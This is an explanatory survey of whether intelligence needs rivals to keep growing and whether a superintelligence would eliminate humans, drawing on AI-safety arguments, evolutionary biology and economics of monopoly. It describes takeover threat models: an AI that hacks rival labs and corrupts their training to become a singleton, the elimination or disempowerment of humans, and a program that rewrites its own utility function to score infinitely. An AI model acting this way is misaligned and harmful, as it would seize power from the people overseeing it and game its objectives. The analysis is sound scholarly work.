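# Whether growth in intelligence needs rivals, and whether a superintelligence would eliminate other agents

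## The two questions and the argument that joins them

Debates about advanced artificial intelligence raise two questions about rivals. The first is whether an agent without rivals can keep growing more intelligent. The second is whether a superintelligence, an intellect far above the best humans in virtually every domain of interest, would eliminate the agents around it, including humans. Biologists, economists and machine-learning researchers have worked on the first, mostly without superintelligence in mind, while philosophers and AI-safety researchers have worked on the second. A hopeful argument connects the two questions. If a mind needs rivals to keep improving, then a mind that wants to keep improving has a reason to leave its rivals alive, and those rivals might include humans.

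That argument has more steps than the short version suggests, and people use its main words, "competition" above all, for several different things.

### Intelligence and goals

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They gave the definition in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* and compared it with others in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), where they chose not to include resource limits in it. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) ranks theirs among the definitions closest to a consensus. Because the definition requires a wide range of environments, a program that only improves at one board game gains little intelligence in this sense. Legg and Hutter leave the choice of goals open.

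In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. One of his examples is an AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* explains that the thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people will build. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) examines the objection that an intellect better than ours in virtually every domain would also be better at ethics.

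An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Bostrom thinks that agents with very different final goals would share many instrumental ones, including staying in existence, acquiring resources and becoming more intelligent. Such agents would often also have reason to remove potential threats, which is the starting point of the argument that a superintelligence would eliminate other agents.

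Bostrom also introduced the word "singleton" for a world order with one highest-level decision-maker able to prevent threats to its own supremacy. An AI or a world government could fill that position. A singleton can let other agents live so long as none of them can challenge it, so we need to distinguish elimination (destroying an agent) from disempowerment (leaving it alive without influence). A singleton cannot have a peer, meaning another agent of roughly equal power, such as a second superintelligence.

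### What open-ended growth means

Open-ended growth is improvement that keeps producing new abilities and does not settle at a fixed level. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, made the idea exact by bringing in an observer. A system turns out a series of products, which they call artifacts: aircraft designs, say, or successive versions of a game-playing program. The observer watches the series, learns from it and tries to predict what will come. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the observer's error in predicting artifact number $T$ after seeing the first $t$ of them. The system is novel if, for an observer who stops learning at any point, there is always a harder artifact further on:

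$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

It is learnable if seeing more of the series always improves the prediction of what is still to come:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over whatever is random in the artifacts. A system that meets both conditions is open-ended for that observer.

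Hughes and colleagues use a television to illustrate the two ways a system can fail to be open-ended. A screen of pure static stops being novel once the observer has worked out its statistics, because only chance remains. If someone keeps switching the set to a new and arbitrary kind of static, the surprises continue, but the series is not learnable because studying earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A machine that designs aircraft may be open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering, but not for a mouse, which could not learn the principles, or for an alien with vast aerospace knowledge, who would find nothing new in the designs. A superintelligence with a better memory than ours might go on finding its own output open-ended after humans could no longer follow it.

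Growth can also pass this test for a while and then stop. AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants, kept showing new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off. Hughes and colleagues call such a system finitely open-ended. They count the Go program AlphaGo as open-ended for human observers, who learn from its play and still lose to later versions, but its discoveries are limited to Go. On Legg and Hutter's definition, open-ended growth of *intelligence* would need new abilities across many environments.

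Hughes and colleagues' criterion for open-endedness does not refer to an opponent. An earlier list of conditions, by Soros and Stanley in 2014, required individuals to meet some minimal criterion before they reproduce, which makes selection part of the definition of open-endedness. Hughes and colleagues dropped the requirement that the system be evolutionary, so under their definition, evidence could disprove the claim that growth needs rivals.

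### Five things called competition

People who say that competition produces intelligence may mean any of five things by "competition". These usually occur together, but each can occur without the others, or almost without them.

| Sense | Meaning | An example of it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | An independent agent that adapts to you and whose success comes partly at your expense | Two people play rock-paper-scissors for no stakes, each trying to guess the other's next throw |
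| Selection pressure | The tendency of an environment to preserve or multiply some variants and remove others | A frost in a roomy field kills one variety of bean seedling and spares the other |
| Challenge | Any problem that rewards greater ability, whether or not another agent poses it | A mathematician works alone on an unproved conjecture |
| Diversity | The presence of many different agents, methods or environments | A seed bank keeps thousands of varieties of wheat in a freezer |
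| Scarcity | Less of some resource than the agents present could use | A castaway has ten tins of food and no way of finding more |

Some of these examples don't fit perfectly. Guessing an opponent's throw takes a little skill, though the skill required never rises. The frost example requires at least two varieties, and the frost reduces their diversity.

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) uses "challenge" more narrowly, to mean a *change* in the problems that an adapting species or learner faces. Even in this sense, a challenge can arise without a rival. The paper mentions animals that reach an uninhabited island by chance, where ways of foraging that failed on the crowded mainland now work.

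On a savannah or in a market, all five are present at once, so an observer who sees abilities rise cannot easily tell which of them caused the rise. Engineers can separate them. AlphaGo learned through self-play, against copies or earlier versions of itself, so it always had an opponent, but never an independent one. POET, another system that Hughes and colleagues count as open-ended, pairs each agent with a terrain that grows harder as the agents improve. Its agents face challenge and diversity but have no opponent to beat.

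### The argument for sparing rivals

With the terms fixed, the hopeful argument runs as follows.

1. Open-ended growth needs rivals.
2. A superintelligence would want its intelligence to keep growing.
3. No substitute under its own control would serve as well as independent rivals.
4. The benefit of having rivals outweighs what they cost and threaten.
5. Humans are among the agents that can play this part.

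Therefore a superintelligence would not eliminate humans.

This argument is a reconstruction. Published writers tend to defend only one or two of its steps, often for purposes unrelated to human survival.

Leibo and colleagues give the most vivid case for premise 1. They describe a solitaire game in which a player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and once the player has found it, there is nothing left to learn. If an opponent places a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia. The opponent's improvements keep changing the problem, and Leibo and colleagues call this self-generated sequence of challenges an autocurriculum. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) goes further, claiming that an autocurriculum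 in theory makes unbounded growth of innovation possible, limited only by the range of strategies the environment allows and the agents' capacity to learn.

Premise 1 is stronger than either claim. Both works present rivals as a way to get growth, whereas the premise is that growth requires them. Leibo and colleagues accept that a solipsist's ceiling would rise even without rivals if somebody kept supplying more varied and complex environments, but they object that this takes too much labour. The premise also doesn't imply that rivals are enough. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) credits arms races with matching each challenge to the abilities of the agents involved, but reports evidence that innovation through arms races alone is limited.

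Premise 2 has two versions. Bostrom treats greater intelligence as an instrumental goal, useful for whatever else the agent wants. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a forum post that draws on the philosopher Nick Land, argues that selection favours agents that value intelligence for its own sake. The difference matters once an agent is clever enough for its other purposes, because an agent that wants intelligence only as a means could then stop seeking more.

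Premise 3 has to account for internal rivals, which are copies, sub-agents or simulated opponents that a system creates and controls to improve itself. If these train a superintelligence as well as outsiders would, it can eliminate all outside agents and still have the opposition it needs. Premise 4 is a difficult comparison between a rival's value and its danger. A rival by definition gains partly at your expense, so its strength, independence and ability to surprise make it both worth having and dangerous.

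Without premise 5, the argument could hold even if a superintelligence preserved a few other machines and no people. The premise also affects what kind of human survival the argument supports, because humans kept in comfort without any power would have no chance of success against a superintelligence and so would not be its rivals. If the argument works, a superintelligence would preserve humans who remain independent and can sometimes win, but the argument does not establish how many of them it would want.

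*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) is perhaps the closest published work to the whole argument. It argues against the scenario in which a superintelligence comes to regard humans as obstacles, and describes a plurality of values as "an essential mechanism through which intelligence remains adaptive". In the table's terms, this is a case for diversity. The paper also notes that a language model already carries a great variety of human values from its training texts. A superintelligence might therefore maintain a plurality of values within itself, so the argument would still need premises 3 and 5 to get from plurality to living humans.

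### The argument that ends in stagnation

Someone can accept that growth in intelligence needs rivals and reach a much bleaker conclusion. On this view, a superintelligence that can remove its rivals does so, because they use resources and might threaten it. Without rivals, its intelligence levels off, but it stays in control of the world.

The blog post *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes how one AI might eliminate its rivals. Several AI projects are racing, and the leader improves itself quickly enough to destroy or cripple competitors that may be only slightly behind, for instance by breaking into their computers and corrupting the systems they are training. It has to do this before they catch up. The competitors' later value as sparring partners is not a factor in this scenario.

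Menezes (2016) gives the most extreme version of the stagnation claim in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*. He imagines a program that solves a sliding-tile puzzle and maximises a utility function, which is a score of 100 for solving the puzzle, minus one for each move. Solving it in two moves scores 98. If the program can rewrite its own utility function, it can score higher by setting the score to infinity and leaving the tiles alone. Menezes expects any designed superintelligence to find this trick eventually and become inert. He thinks evolved ones would avoid this because evolution keeps only what persists, but their drive to persist would override every other concern and endanger humanity. His argument depends on selection pressure rather than on rivals as such, and being useful would not protect humans in either case.

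Two other writers reject the idea that a singleton would stagnate, but neither is hopeful about people. Palladium's *god hates singletons* (2023) argues that minds and political orders hold together only while they act against outside resistance. Without an external enemy, a would-be singleton would split into warring factions, creating new rivals. The essay still allows that the future may be incompatible with natural humanity. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* predicts that a singleton would face hard problems long after its last rival had gone, because it would have to repair itself, police its own descendants and prepare for threats it could not fully model. The paper adds that none of this implies the singleton would love humans.

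The premise that growth needs rivals does not settle whether a superintelligence would eliminate other agents, and it appears in both the hopeful argument and the bleak one. It concerns what growth requires, while elimination depends on what the agent wants, knows and can do. A chess champion may understand that strong challengers keep her sharp and still be delighted when they retire, because she wants the title more than she wants to improve. An AI that counts sand on Boracay might likewise care more about counting than about becoming more intelligent. It might also destroy its rivals before discovering that it needed them to grow.

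Showing that the premise is false would not settle the matter either. If a mind can keep growing alone, one reason for sparing humans disappears, but others may remain. For example, a superintelligence could have human welfare among its final goals. Bostrom thinks it is possible to build one like that, though he suspects it would be technically easier to build one whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi.

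## Whether rivalry made animals and humans intelligent

Evolution is the only process known to have produced intelligence without an intelligent designer, so biology is the natural place to start testing premise 1, the claim that open-ended growth needs rivals. Almost every animal has rivals, and a few animals became intelligent. Biologists disagree about how rivalry and intelligence are connected.

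### How an evolutionary arms race works

For *A New Evolutionary Law* (1973), the American biologist Leigh Van Valen collected the lifespans of 25,000 groups of organisms, mostly from the fossil record. He found that a group's chance of dying out did not depend on how long it had already lasted. If $\lambda$ is the rate of extinction per million years, a starting set of $N_0$ groups shrinks after $t$ million years to

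$$N(t)=N_0e^{-\lambda t}$$

and half of them have gone after $\ln 2/\lambda$ million years. The palaeontologists Bruce Lieberman and Jonathan Hendricks reproduce some of his data in the Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*. Of 180 families of brachiopods (a kind of shellfish) that survived at least 10 million years, only four survived more than 250 million. At a constant rate, that means half of the remaining families died out about every 44 million years.

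This is strange if adaptation makes species better at surviving, because old lineages should then be safer than new ones. Van Valen's answer was that much of a species' environment consists of other species, which are adapting too, as Solé (2022) explains in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*. When one species improves, conditions change for its neighbours, and their responses change conditions for it. Van Valen called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

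Six years later, Dawkins and Krebs explained how such a contest escalates in *Arms races between and within species* (1979). If some foxes are born slightly faster than others, they catch more rabbits, and the rabbits that survive to breed are the faster ones. Ordinary foxes now go hungry, so selection favours still faster foxes, and the cycle repeats. The pressure on the two sides can be unequal. A rabbit that is caught dies, while a fox that fails to catch it only misses a dinner, so selection is stronger on the rabbits. Dawkins and Krebs called this the life-dinner principle.

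They also described how arms races end. One lineage may drive the other extinct, or reach the best design available to it and so keep the other from reaching its own. Both may settle at a point where neither gains from a small change, as flowers and bees have. Other races never settle and instead cycle. Only an endless race could support open-ended growth, but a cycle isn't enough, because the same solutions keep coming back. For example, a bacterium that infects the water flea *Daphnia magna* adapts to the most common type of host. Rare types then do better and become common, and the bacterium adapts to those.

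Even an arms race that escalates need not produce intelligence. Selection favours traits whose benefits against the present opponent outweigh their drawbacks, and in most species that means a thicker shell, longer legs or a stronger poison. Heylighen (1993), in *The Red Queen Principle*, gives the example of trees competing for light. Each gains by growing taller than its neighbours, so the whole forest grows taller, and on average the trees collect no more sunlight than before. When an arms race does improve cognition, the improvement may be very narrow. Birds that cuckoos exploit have become good at spotting a cuckoo's egg, but as Dawkins and Krebs point out, they remain bad at spotting the cuckoo chick.

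Biologists also dispute how much evolution the Red Queen explains. Lieberman and Hendricks object that extinction rates have varied enormously, most obviously in mass extinctions, and that one species seldom drives another to extinction. They prefer the view, which Anthony Barnosky named the Court Jester in 2001, that unpredictable changes in climate and geography drive most large-scale evolution. Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013), in *Reining in the Red Queen*, conclude that the Red Queen "reigns only under a few unusual circumstances". In *Taxonomic survivorship curves*, Van Valen conceded to his early critics only that he had been a little too lenient about poor data. Solé argues that rivals dominate over short periods, while climate and geology matter more over long ones. Experiments provide good support for the short-term claim, but brains in the human lineage grew over millions of years.

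### Rivals of one's own species

Dawkins and Krebs thought that evenly matched arms races between species were unlikely to be important, because competing species tend to drift apart, each specialising in what the other doesn't do. Members of a single species can't avoid each other so easily, because they want the same food and mates, and if they live in groups, they meet every day.

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued in 1976 that primates need their intellect mainly for dealing with one another. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten developed the idea in the 1980s under the name Machiavellian intelligence. In *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, Dunbar and Shultz (2017) describe this theory as one in which group members compete to steal food and mates, and the typical skill is tactical deception, meaning behaviour that misleads another animal. Species that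 deceive more often have a relatively larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles much of its complex processing. An arms race of this kind could favour intelligence directly, because remembering who has deceived them before protects animals in a way that longer legs would not. Once the victims have that memory, the deceivers need better ways to mislead them. Leibo and colleagues' example of Go is similar, since the opponent's skill makes the problem hard.

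Dunbar and Shultz object that if companions mostly exploit each other, it is unclear why animals would live in close groups at all. In Robin Dunbar's own version, the social brain hypothesis in the strict sense, animals benefit from living in a group, and their brains have to keep track of the relationships that hold it together. His best-known evidence is a graph of primate species in which the neocortex ratio (the size of the neocortex relative to the rest of the brain) rises with average group size and shows no relation to the share of fruit in the diet.

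The biologist Richard Alexander emphasized competition between groups rather than individuals. He argued that once early humans had become ecologically dominant, able to cope with predators and hunger better than any competitor, the greatest remaining danger to a human group was another human group. This would explain why a species with few outside enemies kept getting more intelligent. Alexander's *Biology of Moral Systems* (1987) discusses human arms races at length, including the international arms race of the time. In his account, rivalry between groups makes cooperation within them more valuable, so intelligent allies matter as much as intelligent enemies.

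"Social" covers more than rivalry. The primatologist Frans de Waal, quoted by The Montreal Review in *Machiavellian intelligence in primates and Machiavelli*, was uncomfortable calling his chimpanzees Machiavellian, because making peace and returning favours also take much intelligence. In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) tested a version of this idea by evolving small artificial neural networks that played the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. In both games, a player can gain by letting the other do the cooperating. Selection for good decisions favoured more capable networks, which then created selection for still more capability. So a Machiavellian arms race can start among animals whose first problem is how to cooperate.

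### A model of runaway intelligence

*The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence* (Gavrilets and Vose, 2006) presents the most explicit model of such a race. It simulates populations of 50 to 150 individuals who start with no ability to learn from others. Genes control learning ability, which determines how easily a brain picks up a new strategy, and cerebral capacity, which determines how many strategies it can hold. More of either trait lowers an individual's chance of surviving to adulthood.

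Males now and then invent strategies for winning contests over mates, and other males may learn them. Each strategy has a value in competition, and a male's total $m$ is the sum of the values of those he knows. The chance that male $i$ beats male $j$ is

$$p(i,j)=\frac{e^{\gamma[m(i)-m(j)]}}{1+e^{\gamma[m(i)-m(j)]}}$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much an advantage in strategies counts. Since only the difference between the two totals matters, any strategy that both males know cancels out. A trick that wins contests while it is rare is worthless once everybody has it, and the males have to learn more just to keep their place.

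The two traits stay near zero for thousands of generations before the runaway growth begins, because each is useless without the other. A male who can learn strategies but not store them, or store them but not learn them, is burdened by a brain that gives him no benefit. Eventually one trait drifts above zero by chance and lasts long enough for mutations in the other to appear alongside it. With realistic settings, this takes between 5,000 and 25,000 generations. Males then begin to learn from each other, those with better brains father more offspring, and both traits rise quickly. Gavrilets and Vose call this phase the cognitive explosion. The population reaches significant levels of both traits within another 5,000 to 10,000 generations.

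The growth stops for two reasons. Learning ability levels off when the extra matings it brings no longer make up for the extra deaths. Capacity rises to or near the maximum the program allows, so the modellers' choice of maximum partly determines where growth stops. In one of their settings, the average male ends with a learning ability of 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a capacity of 54.5 out of a possible 64. Under the model's survival formula, about one child in ten with such a brain dies because of it before adulthood. The strategies in circulation also become simpler during the explosion, because simple ones spread faster from brain to brain.

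The strength of the rivalry makes a modest difference. Gavrilets and Vose varied the number of females a male fertilises if he wins every contest. Cutting this number from 20 to 5 lowered final learning ability (from 0.36 to 0.30) and final capacity (from 57.0 to 47.5) by a sixth each.

Gavrilets and Vose say that they were testing whether the Machiavellian story is plausible and that their model can't prove it happened. A more serious limitation is that, because they set out to test that hypothesis, strategies in their model are useful only for beating other males in contests over mates. The simulation therefore can't compare rivalry with other sources of intelligence. *Runaway brain-culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (2020) argues that any skill could drive the same process if it is hard to master, has to be learned from others and helps its owner reproduce. Making spears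 would meet these conditions.

### What brain sizes across species show

DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) compared the explanations using data on more than 140 living primate species in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*. Earlier studies had used at most 43, DeCasien told Smithsonian Magazine for *What really made primate brains so big*. They sorted the species by diet (leaves, fruit, a mixture of the two, or a diet with animal protein) and recorded several measures of social life, including group size and mating system. After allowing for body size and for the fact that related species resemble each other, they found that diet predicted brain size but the social measures did not. Fruit-eaters have larger brains than leaf-eaters of the same body size.

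One explanation is that fruit is hard to find, so fruit-eaters need good memories for places and seasons. That is a challenge without a rival, though other animals may get to the fruit first. But the large brain could also have come before the diet. An animal whose brain had grown for some other reason would need richer food, and fruit is richer than leaves. DeCasien and colleagues measured the whole brain, whereas Dunbar's graph concerned the neocortex, so the two results contradict each other less directly than they seem to.

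Later studies have not settled the matter. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) concluded, as their title states, that *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*. Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, found that diet consistently predicted brain size in primates, with some evidence for sociality, while in carnivores the most notable predictor was the size of an animal's home range. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions to social and foraging challenges in primates* (2024) compared 11 variables and found that the results differed between parts of the brain. The distance a species travels each day, a rough measure of how hard it has to work for food, predicted the size of the whole brain and of both prefrontal regions. Population density, a rough measure of social demands, mattered about as much as distance for the frontal pole,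 much less for the whole brain, and not detectably for the other region. According to *Whatever you want* (2019), inconsistent results are "the rule, not the exception" in this field.

The evidence for the social brain hypothesis is weaker outside primates. *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds* (Hardie and Cooney, 2022) studied 1,886 bird species and found that how birds forage and how their young develop strongly affect brain size. Social bonds and territoriality also had effects, but in directions that did not support the hypothesis. *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans* (2012) notes that bears and the weasel family have relatively large brains and live mostly alone.

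None of these studies measures rivalry itself. A larger group contains more competitors, but also more allies, more relatives to learn from and more animals to watch for predators. Even a perfect correlation between group size and brain size would not show which of these led to larger brains. Group size also misses the competition among solitary animals such as bears.

### Putting numbers on the causes of the human brain

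González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, tried to identify causes, not just correlations. They modeled the energy budget of a growing human. The adult brain is about 2% of body weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, and energy that goes to the brain can't go to muscle or to having children. In their model, a larger brain can make up for the energy it uses by giving its owner skills for obtaining more. How much energy those skills bring in depends on which of four kinds of challenge the owner faces: an individual against nature, a group cooperating against nature, an individual against another individual, or a group against another group. For each mixture of challenges, they calculated the brain and body size that should evolve and compared these with real human sizes.

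The mixture that produced a human-sized brain in a human-sized body was 60% individual challenges from nature, 30% cooperative challenges and 10% competition between groups. Competition between individuals, the driving force in Gavrilets and Vose's model, appeared unimportant. The percentages describe the challenges people faced, not how much each contributed to brain growth. Cooperation was associated with smaller brains, probably because individuals who can rely on their companions' skills can put less energy into their own. González-Forero told AFP, in *How human brains became so big* (2018), that the results pointed to difficult ecology combined with culture.

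If this is right, rivals played a small part in the growth of the human brain. But the result depends on how the modellers turned each hypothesis into equations. They assumed that skill brings in energy, while Gavrilets and Vose assumed that it brings mates, and a male who wins mates by cunning might reproduce successfully without obtaining any more food. *Collective action and the collaborative brain* (2015) calls the evidence for ecological explanations relatively weak, and reports that climate and parasites are much less important than population density for skull capacity.

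González-Forero has since changed his causal account. His model in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (2024) reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species (humans and their extinct relatives) without any direct selection for larger brains. Selection acts instead on fertility, through ovarian follicles that mature late in development. Because of the way the body grows, the genetic changes that increase these follicles also enlarge the brain. This link arises only under certain conditions, including a challenging ecology and what seems to be cumulative culture. In *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) compared a model of this kind with data for six hominin species. They want researchers to express every hypothesis about the brain as a model that makes numerical predictions, and then keep the ones that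 fit. González-Forero's fit to the fossils shows that the brain could have tripled in size without an arms race. Supporters of the rivalry account could build such a model too, but until they do, it remains unknown whether an arms race would fit as well.

### Mergers and shared knowledge

Another tradition gives partnership the main role. In 1967 the biologist Lynn Margulis argued that mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in animal and plant cells, descend from free-living bacteria that settled inside another cell. The chloroplasts that let plants use sunlight had a similar origin. Biologists resisted the idea at first but now accept it for both. Few accept her later, broader claim that mergers are the main source of new species.

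Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, extends this idea to intelligence in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). He regards merger as a main cause of complexity from the first cells up to human societies, with each stage combining things that used to exist separately. He illustrates this with an experiment on short random computer programs. The computer repeatedly joins two of them, runs the result, and separates them again, so each program may overwrite part of the other. Eventually programs that copy themselves appear and take over. This happens even with random mutation switched off, so the new programs must come from combinations of existing pieces.

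The experiment is good evidence that novelty can come from combination, but the programs still competed, because self-copying programs spread by overwriting others in a fixed amount of space. Merger produced the new types, and selection determined which of them filled the computer. Merger also leaves part of the history of the cell unexplained. Mitochondria, which came from a merger of two cells, may well have made it possible to have organs that use a lot of energy, such as brains, but mushrooms and oak trees have mitochondria too, so the merger alone does not explain why brains evolved.

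Partnership doesn't always speed up evolution, either. Solé mentions the Red King effect, which Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann described in 2003. Evolving slowly is a disadvantage in a Red Queen race, but when two species help each other, the slower one is likely to get the larger share of the benefits, because the faster one ends up adjusting to it.

Cumulative culture, in which each generation inherits skills and adds to them, is a better candidate for explaining specifically human ability. According to Gavrilets and Vose, human brains stopped growing, or even shrank slightly, over the last 35,000 to 50,000 years. In that time people went from stone tools to spacecraft, so the growth in their abilities must have come mostly from what they knew and could pass on, including writing and mathematics.

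Culture may also explain the earlier growth. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018) presents a model in which large brains evolve to store and use knowledge learned from others. Bigger groups hold more knowledge, so a brain that can absorb it is more useful in them. The model therefore predicts the same link between group size and brain size that Dunbar found, but companions are teachers rather than the opponents of the Machiavellian account. The paper points out that Gavrilets and Vose's simulation might equally count as a model of culture. However, a strategy for beating other males loses its value when everyone knows it, while a way of making fire stays useful. Brains in a cultural species still evolve through selection, so good learners have to leave more descendants than poor ones, but this doesn't require rivals who adapt to each other's tricks.

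### Why the record cannot show that rivals are necessary

To test whether growth in intelligence needs rivals, we would compare lineages that had rivals with lineages that did not. But there is no good example of a lineage without rivals. Bears compete with other bears, and even an animal that reaches an empty island soon has to compete with its own descendants. Because practically all lineages have rivals, finding intelligence only in lineages with rivals would tell us little.

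There is better evidence on whether rivalry is enough to produce intelligence, and it suggests that it isn't. Lions and hyenas have fought over the same parts of Africa for roughly three million years, and Lieberman and Hendricks observe that neither has changed much in form. Most other species that have lived with predators, parasites and competitors never developed anything like human intelligence, and other ways of surviving usually took fewer resources. Even in Gavrilets and Vose's model, which is set up to favour rivalry as an explanation, males compete for mates from the first generation but get no cleverer for thousands of generations, because they lack a useful combination of mutations.

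Rivalry may still have been a cause of human intelligence, perhaps a large one if Alexander is right about competition between groups. But that wouldn't make rivalry necessary for intelligence in every case, because the same trait can have different causes. One species of deer may have become fast because wolves hunted it, and another because it had to cover long distances between waterholes. Humans are a single case, and biologists can't rerun human evolution without rivals to see whether intelligence would still have developed.

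## Whether firms and states without rivals stop improving

Biologists have no lineage without rivals to study, but economists and historians have cases that come closer, such as firms that had a market to themselves and empires whose rulers governed most of the people they knew of. If such firms and states tend to stop improving, that supports premise 1 and the bleak prediction that a singleton would stagnate.

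### The replacement effect

Suppose a firm is the only maker of a product and expects a profit of 60. An invention would raise that profit to 100. The monopolist gains 40 by making the invention, while a newcomer who earns nothing now and would take over the whole market gains 100. If the research costs 50, it is profitable for the newcomer but not for the monopolist. Economists call this the replacement effect, because much of the monopolist's new profit only replaces profit it already had.

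The idea comes from the American economist Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. He compared two industries in which an invention cuts the cost of making one unit from $c$ to $c'$. In one industry a monopolist sells everything, and nobody else can invent. In the other, many firms compete and the inventor charges them a royalty. If the monopolist's profit is $P$ before the invention and $P'$ after it, the monopolist gains $P'-P$. When the invention cuts costs very deeply, the inventor in the competitive industry can collect the whole of $P'$. When the cut is smaller, the royalty can't exceed $c-c'$ per unit, since firms would otherwise go back to the old method, but the inventor still does better than the monopolist:

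$$P'-P<(c-c')\,x'_m<(c-c')\,x_c$$

Here $x'_m$ is the quantity the monopolist sells after the invention and $x_c$ is the quantity the competitive industry sells. A monopolist keeps its price up by selling less, so it has fewer units on which to save money.

Arrow's result is that a monopolist has a weaker incentive to invent than a newcomer, but the monopolist in the example would still pay up to 40 for the invention. The gap also matters less for big inventions, because it never exceeds the profit the monopolist started with. If the invention raised profit to 600 instead of 100, the newcomer would gain 600 and the monopolist 540. A superintelligence that expected very large improvements would have little reason to pass them up on these grounds.

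The example changes if a newcomer will make the invention when the monopolist doesn't, leaving the monopolist with only 20. The monopolist now earns 100 if it invents first and 20 if it doesn't, so it gains 80 by inventing, twice as much as before. The newcomer no longer gains 100, because it has to share the market. Two competing firms usually earn less between them than one firm would alone, so if the monopolist keeps 20, the newcomer gets less than 80. The monopolist will therefore outbid the newcomer. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, trace this argument to Richard Gilbert and David Newbery, who published it in 1982. The argument holds even if the newcomer never arrives, so a possible rival can have some of the same effect as an actual one. Arrow considered a temporary monopoly that others could break into closer to competition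 than to monopoly.

Arrow's ranking also concerns cheaper ways of making an existing product, and it can reverse for new products. In the model of *Product Innovation Incentives*, a monopolist who would sell both the old product and the new one has more to gain from innovating than a newcomer competing against the old one, provided the new product is better.

### What large and secure firms can do

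The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter took a different view in 1942, writing that the trail of the most conspicuous progress leads "to the doors of the large concerns" (quoted in Shapiro 2012, *Competition and Innovation*). Research costs money long before it earns any, and a large firm with steady profits can wait for the return. It can also run many projects at once, so that no single failure ruins it. A firm in a fiercely competitive market has less money for research, and no reason to spend it if rivals immediately copy each invention.

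Schumpeter saw market power as a temporary reward for inventing something, and he did not admire monopolies that nobody could dislodge. Shapiro argues that this view is compatible with Arrow's, because Arrow's replacement effect depends on what a firm already has, while Schumpeter was concerned with what it can win and keep. On this account, the firm with the strongest incentive to innovate is one with few sales now and a good chance of gaining many. Shapiro adds that the argument about funding has lost much of its force, because a small firm with a good idea can now raise money from investors.

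Griffith and Van Reenen report two studies of government intervention that found opposite results. Innovation rose substantially after the American government broke up the telephone company AT&T. But a study of American cartels, groups of firms that agree not to compete, found more innovation while the cartels were operating than after prosecutors suppressed them. Its explanation is that the cartels' members had more money for research.

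A singleton would have Schumpeter's advantages to an extreme degree, because it could put any share of the world's resources into research and would have no imitators to fear. But it would also have Arrow's handicap, since nothing it invented would win a market from anyone else.

### The inverted U

If both economists are right about something, innovation might be highest at some middling level of competition. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, found this pattern in data on 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by counting the American patents that the average firm in an industry took out each year, giving more weight to patents that later patents cited more often. They measured competition by how little profit firms made. For each firm $i$ they calculated

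$$l_i=\frac{\text{operating profit}-\text{financial cost}}{\text{sales}}$$

and they defined an industry's level of competition as 1 minus the average of $l_i$. At a value of 1, firms earn nothing beyond their costs, including the cost of capital. At 0.9, they keep 10 pence of each pound they take.

Patents rose with competition until the competition measure reached about 0.95, close to the middle of the data, and then fell, a pattern economists call an inverted U. Innovation can itself change the amount of competition, for example when a successful inventor drives other firms out. To allow for that, Aghion and colleagues used policy changes that affected competition, including the Thatcher government's privatisations, the European single market and rulings by the British competition authority, and still found an inverted U.

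Their explanation uses a model in which each industry has two firms, either level in technology or one step apart. In a simple example, a leader earns 100 and a laggard earns nothing. Level firms' earnings depend on how hard they compete. If they collude perfectly, each earns 50, so pulling ahead and catching up are each worth 50. If they compete without restraint, each earns nothing. Pulling ahead is then worth 100, while catching up brings no immediate profit and only gives the laggard a chance to take the lead later. So fiercer competition makes level firms innovate more, to escape it, and makes laggards innovate less.

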